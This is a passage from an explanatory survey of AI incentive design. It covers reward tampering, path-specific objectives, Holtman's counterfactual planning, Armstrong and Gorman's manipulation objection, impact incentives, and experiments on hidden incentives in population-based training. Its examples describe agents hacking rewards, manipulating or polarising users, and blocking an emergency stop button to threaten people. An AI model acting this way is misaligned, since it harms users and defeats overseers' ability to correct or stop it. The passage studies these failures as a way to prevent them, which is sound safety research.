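| Counterfactual reward | Future states and how the user would have set the function | A safe policy that doesn't manipulate the user |
| Belief-based reward | Its own future beliefs | A reward function that interprets those beliefs correctly |

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function needs the fewest capabilities, because it doesn't have to predict how people will change that function. But even this agent must be able to predict states and apply a reward function to them. Many reinforcement learning systems do neither, since they learn directly from the rewards they receive.

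Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, adapt the idea of judging by current standards to such systems. Their method adds a learned model of the reward and checks new experiences before the agent learns from them:

1. Make two copies of the agent. Train one on its stored experiences plus the new one, and the other on the stored experiences alone.
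2. Estimate how well each copy would do, using the agent's current estimates of reward and long-term value.
3. Discard the new experience if the copy that learned from it does worse.

Suppose an agent accidentally finds a button that gives a large reward for nothing. A copy trained on this experience seeks out the button and neglects the task, so it scores lower by the agent's current estimates than a copy trained without the experience. The agent then discards the experience. If the estimated return is always within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the trained copy's true return by at most 2ε compared with the other copy, because the two estimates can be off by ε in opposite directions.

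The method prevented reward hacking in the small environments where Opryshko and colleagues tested it, but it needs some initial experience that contains no hacking. In one environment, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method worked only when the designers supplied a model that tracked the tomatoes' actual state. Without that model, the agent can't use its current standards to distinguish a watered tomato from one that only looks watered.

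The check also protects whatever the agent has already learned to value, including mistakes. Opryshko and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent repeatedly collected boosts instead of following the track. If the learned reward already includes points for boosts, the check won't reject this behaviour. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues accept that their own designs don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function either. In their grid, the agent that ignores changes collects diamonds only because the user sets the right numbers.

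## Objectives that leave out chosen causal paths

Several of the designs against reward tampering score an action as though it had no effect on some variable, such as the stored reward function. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this idea into a general method that also covers other variables, such as a user's political opinions.

### Delicate states

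Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political opinions are an example. Few designers would want to specify which opinions a recommender should be rewarded for producing, and a recommender that can increase its reward by changing opinions could do a lot of damage.

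A state can be subtle even when an agent's designers know exactly what they want. If the state is the program that computes the reward, an agent that rewrites the program can delete the penalty for rewriting it. If the state is a market price, rewarding a trading system for moving it may be illegal. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as we do when we ask judges to apply the law regardless of the political consequences. Choosing which states to treat as delicate is therefore partly an ethical decision.

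Leaving a delicate state out of the reward function isn't enough. A recommender scored only on clicks still has an incentive to change users' opinions. Farquhar and colleagues want to remove that incentive without having to specify which opinions are good.

Removing a system's incentive to control part of the state makes the system safe only if that part is also stable, meaning that influence without a motive rarely harms it. "Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" compares such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. Similarly, making software users type out a command in full before they delete their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder.

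Political opinions may be fairly stable, since most people hear arguments from many directions and can think for themselves. But if the posts that interest a user most also happen to radicalise them, a recommender that picks interesting posts would radicalise its users without any incentive to do so. One such example is enough to show that a state is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is much harder to prove, and treat it as an empirical matter of degree.

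### Scoring an action with inserted values

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, defined the effect that one variable has on another through a restricted set of paths. A path-specific objective uses such an effect as a training score. To score an action a, we do the following:

1. Divide the state of the environment into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, which the system may use freely.
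2. Choose a default action b, and fix the policy for all later steps so that only the present decision is open.
3. Work out the values that Z would take at each later step if the system took the default action. Call these values Z_b.
4. Run the model with the real action a and the same noise. Let S respond to the action, but wherever Z would affect anything, insert Z_b.
5. Add up the rewards.

The score is therefore

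E[U_{a, Z_b}]

Strictly, the path-specific effect is this quantity minus the expected utility of the default action. Subtracting that utility lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one is best.

Holtman gives a suitable example in the discussion of Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A recommender lines up five posts, and at each link the user either clicks through to the next post or leaves. The user follows a link to a cat post with probability 0.5. They follow the first link to a panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it changes their opinion of pandas, and they then click on every later panda post. We can treat the user's opinion of pandas as delicate and take cat posts as the default:

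- Five cat posts earn 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.063 + 0.031 = 0.97 expected clicks.
- Five panda posts really earn 0.4 × 5 = 2 expected clicks, because anyone who clicks once clicks five times.
- With the user's original opinion inserted, each panda link has a probability of 0.4, and the five posts score 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.026 + 0.010 = 0.66.

An ordinary recommender shows pandas. One with the path-specific objective shows cats and gives up about one click per user.

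This works for any click rates. The inserted values come from a run with the default action, so they are the same whichever action the system takes. The model that produces the score therefore has no path from the action to Z, and the theorem on instrumental control incentives implies that there can be no such incentive on Z.

When the system acts over several steps, we have to cut both the arrows from its actions to the delicate state and the arrows from the robust state to the delicate state to remove its incentive to control the delicate state. Suppose a post makes a user visit the site more often, and frequent visits gradually change their opinions. If we cut only the arrow from posts to opinions, the system could still gain by changing opinions through more frequent visits.

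All of these arrows remain in the real environment. The proof applies to the modified model because the trained system's policy is optimal there, so the system may still change opinions as a side effect. Holtman points out that if every available post changes someone's opinion of something, the recommender will influence opinions whichever post it shows.

### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person standing beside a river blocks the short path, and the agent can knock them into the water. In this example, the delicate state is the person's position.

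| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person in and then takes the short path, which earns 10. If we keep the push but overwrite the person's position with "on the path", the short path stays blocked and the agent earns nothing. The difference of 10 confirms that the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the person's position.

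For the path-specific agent, we insert the person's current position at every later step. While the person stands on the short path, pushing them appears to achieve nothing, because that path scores 0 before and after the push. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it.

If the person has already fallen in, the inserted position is "in the river". The short path then scores 10, and the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. They also test an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time and so sometimes pushes the person by accident. After an accidental push, it takes the short path. Its average reward is 1.43.

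In such a simple setting, the designers could add a penalty for pushing people into rivers. Farquhar and colleagues use a penalty of 11 to check the agents' behaviour. Under this corrected reward, the ordinary agent scores −1, the path-specific agent 1 and the error-prone path-specific agent 0.9. The path-specific agents did not need the penalty to behave this way, which matters for states where nobody can specify one.

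The example also shows why safety depends on stability. Suppose the quickest way onto the long path earned 1.1 instead of 1, but knocked the person into the river as the agent went by. The path-specific agent would choose it because the extra 0.1 comes from saving time, so leaving out the causal path through the person's position doesn't change the score.

### Where the inserted values come from

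Designers need to estimate how the delicate state would have evolved after the default action, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it. To compare them using invented numbers, suppose a recommender is running during an election campaign and a user's interest in politics is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Value inserted for day ten | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline: simulate a default policy, such as showing random posts | 0.65, if random posts distract the user a little from the campaign | A good simulation of the user and a default policy they trust |
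| State baseline: apply a rule for how the state usually changes | 0.7, if interest rises by 0.02 a day | Knowledge of how the state tends to change |
| Fixed state: keep the present value | 0.5 | A measurement of the present value, and little change over time |

Farquhar and colleagues regard the policy baseline as the most principled method and the other two as approximations. All three require measuring the delicate state at least partly, which is difficult when that state is a person's beliefs.

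A bad default policy can lead to bad behaviour. Suppose the ice-cream agent's default policy pushes the person on the first step. The inserted position is then "in the river" from the second step onwards, whatever the agent does. Pushing scores 10 over two steps, and so does walking up to the blocked path and trying again. The agent therefore has no incentive to push, as the theorem guarantees, but also no reason to avoid pushing. If it waits instead, it finds the person still standing there, repeats the calculation and may wait forever.

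The value inserted for the delicate state must not depend on anything downstream of the action, or the path from the action to that state comes back. If the value depends on the policy being trained, the usual proofs that training converges no longer apply. Inserting the value that the agent's behaviour actually produces restores the ordinary objective and its incentives.

### Why experiments can't settle the score

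A quantity is identifiable from experiments if the results of all possible interventions would determine its value. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when path-specific effects are identifiable in this sense. Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Each of these except the headaches affects survival directly.

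Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival directly, so we need to know whether a patient has pneumonia with AZT. Pneumonia also affects antibiotic use, so we need to know whether the same patient would have had pneumonia without AZT. No experiment shows both for one patient. We can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

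A path-specific effect is generally not identifiable if the action influences a variable W that leads to the outcome along both a path we count and a path we leave out. Statisticians call W a recanting witness. If the noise terms are independent, every path-specific effect without a recanting witness is identifiable. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains the underlying restriction that each arrow out of the treatment can carry only one treatment value. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes effects with a recanting witness as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions.

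In a system that acts over several steps, the robust state after the first action is a recanting witness. It affects later rewards directly, which the objective is meant to include, and also through the delicate state, which the objective is meant to leave out. With only one step, the robust state has no time to affect the delicate state, so it is not a recanting witness.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Whichever of two posts users read on a site on Monday, half of them return on Tuesday morning and half on Tuesday evening. Morning visitors are cheerful and see funny posts, while evening visitors are gloomy and see sad ones. Users click on a post if and only if it matches their mood. We treat mood as delicate and the time of the visit as robust, and we want to score one of Monday's posts using the other as the default.

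Everyone clicks on Tuesday whichever post they read on Monday. The path-specific score keeps the real time of the visit but inserts the mood that the user would have had after the default post. Consider two possible populations:

- Monday's post makes no difference to when anyone returns. The inserted mood then always matches the post, and the score is 1.
- Everyone who would return in the morning after one post would return in the evening after the other. The inserted mood never matches, and the score is 0.

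Experiments give the same results in both populations, because nobody can read only the first post on Monday and also read only the second. This would be true even if we assigned visiting times and moods.

A simulator's designers can distinguish them by saving the random numbers from one run, changing Monday's post and running it again with the same numbers. This gives both visiting times for the same simulated user. The answer is exact for the simulator, but its accuracy for real users depends on how well the simulator models what each of them would have done.

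Another solution is to assume that certain outcomes are independent across hypothetical situations. Assuming this of the two visiting times gives a score of 0.5, which is wrong for both populations. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) uses such an assumption to identify an effect in which the shared variable keeps its default value on every path. For the recommender, using this effect would also mean ignoring the real change in visiting time, which the designers wanted to count.

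These difficulties don't invalidate the proof that there is no control incentive. Even a poor estimate of the user's mood removes the incentive to control that mood, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action. If the designers estimate the inserted mood from the visiting time they actually observe, the estimate depends on Monday's post and the incentive can return. Even without the incentive, an inaccurate estimate can make the system choose bad posts.

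### Earlier designs as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues use path-specific objectives to reinterpret several earlier proposals, which differ in what they protect and which values they insert:

| Design | Delicate state | Inserted value |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | The preferences in the frozen model |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The later reward function | The current reward function |
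| Counterfactual reward | The later reward function | The function that would have resulted from a safe policy |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces the reward | Its state after a separate action drawn from the same policy |

Decoupled approval takes its values from the policy in training, which Farquhar and colleagues otherwise advise against. They also include a method by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike that moves learning systems between groups of users. This method only weakens the incentive, because it reuses the same groups after a fixed number of steps. The closest forerunner is a 2016 proposal by Taylor for maximising a quantity while ignoring effects through some channel. It mostly covered single decisions and had no separate robust state.

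These proposals all remove an incentive and rely on the protected state being stable. A frozen preference model is safe only if posts chosen to suit the user's old opinions don't happen to damage the new ones. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function is safe only if it's unlikely to alter the stored function by accident.

### Counterfactual planning

Holtman develops a related method in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. He uses two diagrams to describe an agent. The first shows the learning world, which is the environment where the agent collects data. The second shows the planning world, a model that the designers deliberately make inaccurate. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and carries it out in the learning world.

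Holtman's main example is an agent that makes paperclips and has a terminal through which people can upload a better reward function. Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips now or use the terminal to install a function that gives 10^10000 points per step. An agent that plans with an accurate model installs the function, even if the attempt has only a 1% chance of success. Holtman redraws the planning world so that every later reward depends on the terminal's current signal instead of its later ones. In this planning world, installing the new function earns 0 points on the first step and has no advantage afterwards, so the agent makes paperclips.

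Farquhar and colleagues cut the path between the action and the delicate state, while Holtman cuts the path between the later signal and the reward. Either cut is enough for the theorem to apply. Holtman's agent takes the same actions as his earlier agent with the compensating reward, but this time the diagram shows that the path is missing.

Holtman also uses the method for an emergency stop button. In the planning world, pressing the button has no effect on the agent, so the agent gains nothing directly by preventing it. But the agent might consider threatening people to make them produce more paperclips, and predict that the threat will work better if the agent first blocks access to the button. Holtman calls this an indirect incentive. The theorem doesn't rule it out, because a path still leads from the button through people's behaviour to the number of paperclips.

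For this reason, Holtman wrote in the discussion of *Counterfactual control incentives* that he had chosen to say such designs "suppress" an incentive rather than "remove" it. Farquhar and colleagues say "remove", and the theorem supports that word for a precisely defined variable in a given model. But readers may mistake a result about one variable for a result about the physical object it belongs to.

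The redrawn diagram makes the agent indifferent to the terminal's later signals, but the agent could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping scrap metal nearby that is easier to get. This makes dismantling the terminal a poor way to get metal, although the path from the terminal's parts to the reward is still in the diagram.

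## Counterexamples and assumptions behind the proofs

The paperclip agent might take its terminal apart for the metal, although it has no incentive to control the terminal's later signals. Changing one click rate is enough to show that the repaired recommender can harm its users in much the same way.

### Polarising users as a side effect

The repaired recommender's score is the number of clicks that a frozen model of the user's original opinions predicts. When neutral users clicked on political posts with probability 0.4, this was enough to make the recommender switch to calm posts. Now suppose they click with probability 0.6, and everything else stays as it was:

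| Post | Neutral user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Political | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The frozen model predicts 0.5 clicks for the calm post and 0.6 for the political one, so the recommender shows the political post. The user becomes polarised, and real clicks rise to 0.8. A recommender with the original objective would also have shown the political post.

The theorem still holds. If we overwrite the polarised opinion with a neutral one, predicted clicks stay at 0.6, because the new opinion has no path to the score. Polarising the user is a side effect of choosing a post that the user already liked better. Carey gives the same explanation of how a video recommender could change its users' preferences unintentionally. The persuasive videos may be ones that users want to click on before their preferences change.

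Subtractive intent, another concept from Carey's thesis, helps to explain why the repair worked at 0.4 but not at 0.6. Under the original objective, the political post beats the calm one by 0.8 to 0.5. If the political post had no effect on opinion, it would earn 0.4 in the first version and 0.6 in the second. In the first version it would then lose to the calm post, so the recommender has subtractive intent to influence opinion. In the second version it would still win, so the recommender has no such intent, although both versions have an instrumental control incentive. The repair changes the recommender's choice only in the first version, where the political post would not win without polarising the user.

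At 0.6, the repair can still make a difference if the recommender has more posts to choose from. Suppose there is also an inflammatory post that polarises users, with click rates of 0.55 for a neutral user and 0.95 for a polarised one. A recommender rewarded for real clicks will pick this post. The repaired recommender will pick the ordinary political post, which still polarises users, because it gains nothing from posts that exploit polarisation better.

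Holtman doubts that designers could build an accurate frozen model in practice. One user's clicks reveal too little about that user's opinions, so a real recommender has to pool data from many users, for example by sorting them into interest groups. Pooling makes it hard to separate users' original opinions from those they acquired by reading earlier posts. Training on a single post per user, as Carey and colleagues suggest, would avoid this problem but leave much less data, which could make the recommendations much worse.

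### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Armstrong and Gorman argue that a system can go on behaving as a manipulator would after its designers have removed the incentive to manipulate. Their example is a mobile game that sells weapons. The system chooses a new player's first opponent, and its score is the amount the player then spends. It can raise this score by picking a strong opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference, and buys it. The path is

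opponent → player's ranking of the weapons → purchase

To remove the incentive to manipulate the ranking, the designers change the score to the amount the player would spend with their original ranking.

In the first version of the example, the system chooses between an opponent with a plain longsword and an equally skilled opponent with a flashy, expensive sword. The player knows at the start that the two swords are equally good. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the second makes the player overrate the flashy sword. With the original ranking inserted, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match. The repair works in this version because the system no longer gains by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

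Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. Fighting with a mace takes different skills, and a player who watches an opponent use one starts to learn them. The choice of opponent therefore changes the player's ranking and the player's skills together. If the longsword costs 5 and the mace 20 (invented prices), the system's records contain only two kinds of case:

| Opponent's weapon | Skills learned | Ranking afterwards | Amount spent |
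|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace overrated | 20 |

To score the mace opponent, the system has to predict what a player with mace skills and the original ranking would buy. No such player appears in the records, and two rules fit the records perfectly:

- The ranking determines the purchase. The player would buy the longsword, so the mace opponent scores 5.
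- The skills determine the purchase. The player would buy the mace, so the mace opponent scores 20.

A system that learns the second rule picks the mace opponent for every player, just as it would have without the repair. The system has no instrumental control incentive on the ranking, because the ranking has no path to the score. But skills and ranking always change together in the records, so the system can use skills as a stand-in for the ranking. Armstrong and Gorman expect this to happen generally when a protected variable shares information with an unprotected one. Inserting the original value may weaken the correlation between manipulative actions and high scores, but they see no reason to expect it to remove that correlation.

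More varied data might not help. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are, and so keeps the original ranking, but buys the mace because it looks good. If a few unusual players like this are the only ones who face the mace and keep their ranking, the system will use them to predict what everyone else would buy, and will choose all its players' opponents based on that prediction.

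### Replies to the objection

Everitt agreed that a system can influence a variable without having a control incentive on it, especially if the variable is correlated with the score. In his view, the concept captures the system's instrumental goals, because controlling a variable can be a means to a higher score only if the diagram admits the incentive. He and his co-authors added "instrumental" to the name to distinguish this kind of control from side effects. Armstrong replied that the problem was "more dangerous than that", since the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here.

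Armstrong's reply identifies a real difference between side effects. When a fitness system causes people to dirty their gym clothes, training doesn't make the system better at dirtying them. In the game, training favours whichever opponents appear to sell the most maces. If the ranking is the real cause of the purchases, these are likely to be the opponents who distort the ranking most. Under the definition, that distortion is still a side effect.

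The graphical test does detect an instrumental control incentive on the player's skills in the mace example. The incentive exists because, under the second rule, replacing mace skills with sword skills would lower the score from 20 to 5. An analyst who checked every variable would find this incentive, but might see no harm in a system that teaches people to use a mace.

Holtman thought that part of the trouble came from an unusual diagram. Armstrong and Gorman draw skills and ranking as the only routes from the opponent to the purchase, and leave the connection between them implicit. Holtman's diagram adds an arrow from skills to ranking and a direct arrow from the opponent to the purchase, since an opponent could, for example, steal everything the player owns and so make the player buy replacements. These arrows show that inserting the original ranking leaves other paths open. The designers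 can then insert the player's original skills as well.

If the designers keep finding such variables and treating them the same way, the system gets steadily worse at selling weapons. Holtman remarks that choosing opponents with a random number generator would be a simpler way to achieve this.

Inserting the original skills also doesn't determine which rule the system learns. The records fit a third rule equally well, in which the opponent's weapon determines the purchase directly, and a system that learns this rule will still choose the mace opponent. To find out which rule is true, the designers have to break the correlation between the opponent's weapon and the player's ranking of the weapons. They could tell some players after a match against the mace that the two weapons are equally good. If those players believe it and buy the longsword, the distorted ranking caused the mace purchases.

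In earlier work, Armstrong avoided the problem by choosing a random future event as the variable to protect. Such an event shares no information with anything the system can affect now. In the counterfactual oracle, for example, a random draw decides whether anyone reads the answer. Designers can't do the same for a player's opinion of a mace, because the match changes that opinion.

### Impact incentives

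Carey defines a wider concept, the impact incentive, which covers side effects as well as instrumental control. It compares the value of a variable W under the optimal policies with its value under a baseline policy π′ that the analyst chooses. Let δ be a measure of the distance between two values of W, and let c be a threshold above zero. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π* gives

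δ(W_π*, W_π′) > c

for at least one setting of the noise.

We can apply this to the repaired recommender by counting a neutral opinion as 0 and a polarised one as 1, taking δ as the difference between them, and setting c to 0.5. The baseline policy shows calm posts. If neutral users click on political posts with probability 0.6, the only optimal policy polarises them. The distance is 1, so there is an impact incentive on opinion. If they click with probability 0.4, the optimal policy shows calm posts, so the distance is 0 and there is no impact incentive. With political posts as the baseline, both answers would reverse, so an analyst has to justify the choice of baseline.

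This concept has its own graphical test. A diagram admits an impact incentive on W if and only if W and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. They can be on separate branches, as in the repaired recommender:

- posts → influenced opinions
- posts → predicted clicks

There is no impact incentive on W if the decision doesn't affect W or doesn't affect any utility node. In the first case, every policy leaves W unchanged, so the distance from the baseline is always zero. In the second, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at zero distance from itself. For the other half of the proof, Carey builds a model in which W and the utility both equal the decision, which is 0 or 1. The only optimal choice is 1, so W differs from its value under a baseline policy that always chooses 0.

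If a path runs from the decision through W to a utility node, then W and the utility node are both downstream of the decision. The wider test therefore flags every variable that the test for instrumental control flags, and usually many more. For example, it flags a user's sleep, vocabulary and shopping if posts can affect them. The designers could rule out an impact incentive on opinions only by stopping posts from influencing opinions, which they can't do.

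They can limit the impact by subtracting a penalty, λ × δ, from the score. The political post then scores 0.6 − λ and the calm post 0.5, so any λ above 0.1 makes the repaired recommender choose the calm post. Carey points out that this kind of penalty, called an impact measure, brings back an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because the recommender now gains by keeping opinions close to their baseline values.

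The designers may want this. If political campaigners are filling the site with extremist posts, a recommender with the penalty has an incentive to suppress those posts. But it also has an incentive to stop users from discovering new interests. Carey therefore recommends a path-specific objective when designers are worried about deliberate manipulation, and an impact measure when they know what value a variable should have and want to prevent any drift from it.

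As with a path-specific objective, no experiment can show what each user would have thought under the baseline policy. Carey suggests comparing the distributions of opinions under the two policies instead, which an experiment can measure. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose half the users start out neutral and half polarised, and calm posts would leave them that way. A recommender that swapped the two groups' opinions would change every user without changing the distribution.

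### Arrows that designers overlook

The proofs also assume that the diagram is correct. Everitt, Carey and colleagues say that designers often know the causal relationships, because many arrows follow from how they built the system and its objective. This argument is stronger for what happens inside a training program than for the people, companies and computers around it.

Not every omission matters equally. The proof that a missing path rules out an incentive compares two runs with the same noise, and it works for each setting of the noise separately. It therefore still holds if the designers overlook a common cause, such as a news event that affects both a user's opinions and their free time. An overlooked common cause can mislead someone who estimates click rates from data, but it can't create a control incentive. An overlooked arrow on a route from the decision to the score can. Designers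 are likely to miss such arrows in at least four places:

| Source of the arrow | What the diagram assumes | The overlooked path |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on deployment data | The labels exist before the system answers | answer → world → later labels → later score |
| Selection among models | Only the training score shapes the system | output → users → live results → choice of model |
| Overseers who read outputs | Labels and ratings don't depend on what the system writes | output → overseer's beliefs → label or rating |
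| Physical access to the scoring machinery | A fixed rule computes the score | action → computer that stores the rule → score |

The first kind of arrow can appear without any change to the training code. The bank forecaster couldn't influence its labels when it learned from old records, but it could after its developers published its forecasts and started training it on the outcomes.

Choosing between trained models can undo a fix to the training objective. Suppose a company trains two recommenders on predicted clicks and both get the same score, but one happens to choose posts that polarise people. The company tries both on real users and keeps the one that gets more clicks. Real clicks depend on opinions that the recommender has influenced, so this choice favours the recommender that polarises its users, even though neither had an incentive to polarise them in training. Researchers have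 reproduced this kind of effect in small simulations.

Even in supervised learning, overseers can become part of the path from the system's answer to its score. To save time, a company might show annotators the system's draft answer before they write the correct one. If annotators tend to accept plausible drafts, the draft influences the label. The system can then improve its score by writing drafts that annotators are likely to accept, whether or not the drafts are true.

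An analyst can easily miss that an agent has access to the system that scores it, because a diagram can hide this access without omitting any arrow. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that designers can combine several variables into one node or split one node into several. A standard diagram of reinforcement learning has a single node for the environment's state. Splitting off the reward function as a separate node gives the diagram for reward tampering. Without that split, the path from the action through the reward function is part of the path through the state, so an analyst who checks each named variable will not check the reward function.

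Carey describes another route of influence that a diagram with one agent can miss, in which other people may observe a system's policy and respond to it strategically. If writers notice that a recommender favours political posts, they may write more of them, which changes what the recommender can show and how users react. The writers are responding to the policy as a whole, so this influence doesn't appear among the effects of any single choice of post.

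Causal connections can also change over time, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues say this is hard to express in causal diagrams. For example, a company might give a question-answering system access to email six months after someone drew its diagram. A proof based on that diagram would still be valid for the diagram, but it would no longer apply to the system.

### From optimal policies to trained networks

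Even if the diagram is correct and the theorem rules out an incentive, we don't know which policy a trained network will follow, especially on inputs that weren't in its training data.

Many policies can have the same training loss. For example, the bank forecaster, which learned from old records, could be either of two networks. The first always reports the probability of failure that a bank's description implies. The second does the same for every bank in the records, but if a bank is larger than any of these, it gives whatever forecast would frighten the most depositors. Both networks have the same loss. Even if training leaves out only ten situations, with two possible actions in each, 2^10 = 1,024 policies have the same loss and differ only in those situations.

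The objective doesn't distinguish between such policies, so the outcome depends on which networks the training method tends to find. Training would probably not produce the second forecaster, since nothing in the records favours its rule over countless other odd ones. A network that pursues some goal of its own is easier to imagine, because one goal could produce good behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. The video-game agent that learned to go to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin is a harmless example.

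Ties can also occur on inputs that the system saw in training. If a calm post and a political post both have 0.5 predicted clicks, the repaired recommender might choose either one, and the political one polarises users. Armstrong and Gorman note that repairs like this often still allow bad policies and remove only part of the incentive towards them.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues claim that a frozen system still acts as if it were optimising its training reward. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with goals. On this view, the reward need not correspond to anything physical, such as a number in the computer's memory, as long as the predictions are good. They argued in 2019 that existing systems could already be treated this way, and expected this to be increasingly true of more advanced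 ones.

They also describe the stance's limits. Their diagrams model an agent that "knows" the setup it faces, either because someone designed it for that setup or because earlier training prepared it. The stance is less helpful for understanding limited reasoning or inputs an attacker has designed to fool the system. It is hard to apply to a system that modifies or damages itself until it no longer pursues goals, and it doesn't naturally fit a large collection of AI services, even if each service is an agent.

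The "as if" claim can fit all the training data and still be false on new inputs. As long as the coin was at the end of the level, the video-game agent acted as if it wanted the coin and also as if it wanted to reach the end. The intentional stance gives us no reason to prefer the goal the designers wrote down. We can find out which description is right only by testing the trained system in a situation where the two goals lead to different actions.

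Incentive analysis can be defended more modestly, without requiring the claim to hold for every network. Carey and colleagues say that the analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly and assumes a system that is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goal. They want to use it to find training methods that are likely to produce good models, rather than to judge trained models one by one. If controlling a variable raises the score, a process that searches for high scores will tend to find policies that control it, and a more thorough search is more likely to find them.

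We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose a developer trains n recommenders from different random starting points and keeps the one with the highest score. One starting point in a hundred leads to a recommender that polarises its users. If polarising users raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8, the developer will keep a polarising recommender whenever there is at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99^n. This is 1% for a single recommender, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. If polarising users makes no difference to the score, all the recommenders tie and the developer picks one at random, so the probability of keeping a polarising one is 1% for any n.

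Removing the path through opinion doesn't guarantee the second result. If neutral users click on political posts with probability 0.6, recommenders that polarise users score 0.6 under the repaired objective and the others score 0.5. A developer choosing from 100 recommenders again has a 63% chance of keeping one that polarises users, although there is no control incentive on opinion. A stronger search leaves a variable alone only if policies that change it score no better than policies that don't. The developer needs the click rates as well as the diagram to check this.

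We also learn little from the defence about a network that has acquired a goal of its own. To apply the graphical test to it, we would need a different diagram, with the network's goal as the utility node and arrows for whatever it believes it can influence. Carey's definition of intent already uses a model of the agent's beliefs instead of the real environment. Designers can read the training objective in their own code, but they would have to study the network to learn its goal and beliefs.

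## Experiments in small simulated environments

Choosing among trained systems by their live results can restore an incentive that the training objective lacks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small environments to observe this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's inputs that its own outputs cause, such as a change in who visits a news site and what they want to read.

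A shift that a system causes in its own data can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions prevents crashes. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know when a learner causes such a shift to raise its score, even though its designers meant it to ignore that option. They call an incentive hidden if the learner would behave as though it weren't there, even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

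### A test for myopic learners

In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't observe. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0.

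Because the learner's objective is myopic, no path leads from its action through the next step to its score, so it should defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. Cooperation here stands for any sacrifice of present reward to change later circumstances, such as giving up a click today to make a user more predictable tomorrow.

A second test covers supervised learning. The learner predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the best predictions are zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Under squared error, a prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected loss by about 0.25 now and lowers it by σ² at the next step, where σ² is the usual variance of the first number. This reduces the total loss over the two steps if σ² is above 0.25, but a learner that minimises only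 its current loss should ignore the later reduction.

Ordinary gradient-based learners passed both tests almost every time.

### How selection restores the incentive

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After each interval of T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly varies the learning rates. Each learner's updates are the inner loop, and the copying is the outer loop. In these tests, the outer loop compared the learners' scores on the last step of each interval.

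Suppose a learner cooperates with probability c at every step of the prisoner's dilemma. After the first step, its expected reward is

c − c/2 − 1/2 = (c − 1)/2

The term c is the benefit of having cooperated on the previous step, and c/2 is the penalty for cooperating now. The inner loop treats the previous action as fixed, so it responds only to the penalty and reduces c. The outer loop compares whole learners. A learner that cooperates often now probably also did so on the previous step, so its reward rises with c, and the outer loop favours cooperators. Selection by the outer loop therefore restores the kind of term that the gradient left out for the bank forecaster.

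Learners under population-based training often failed both tests when the population was large and the intervals were short. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

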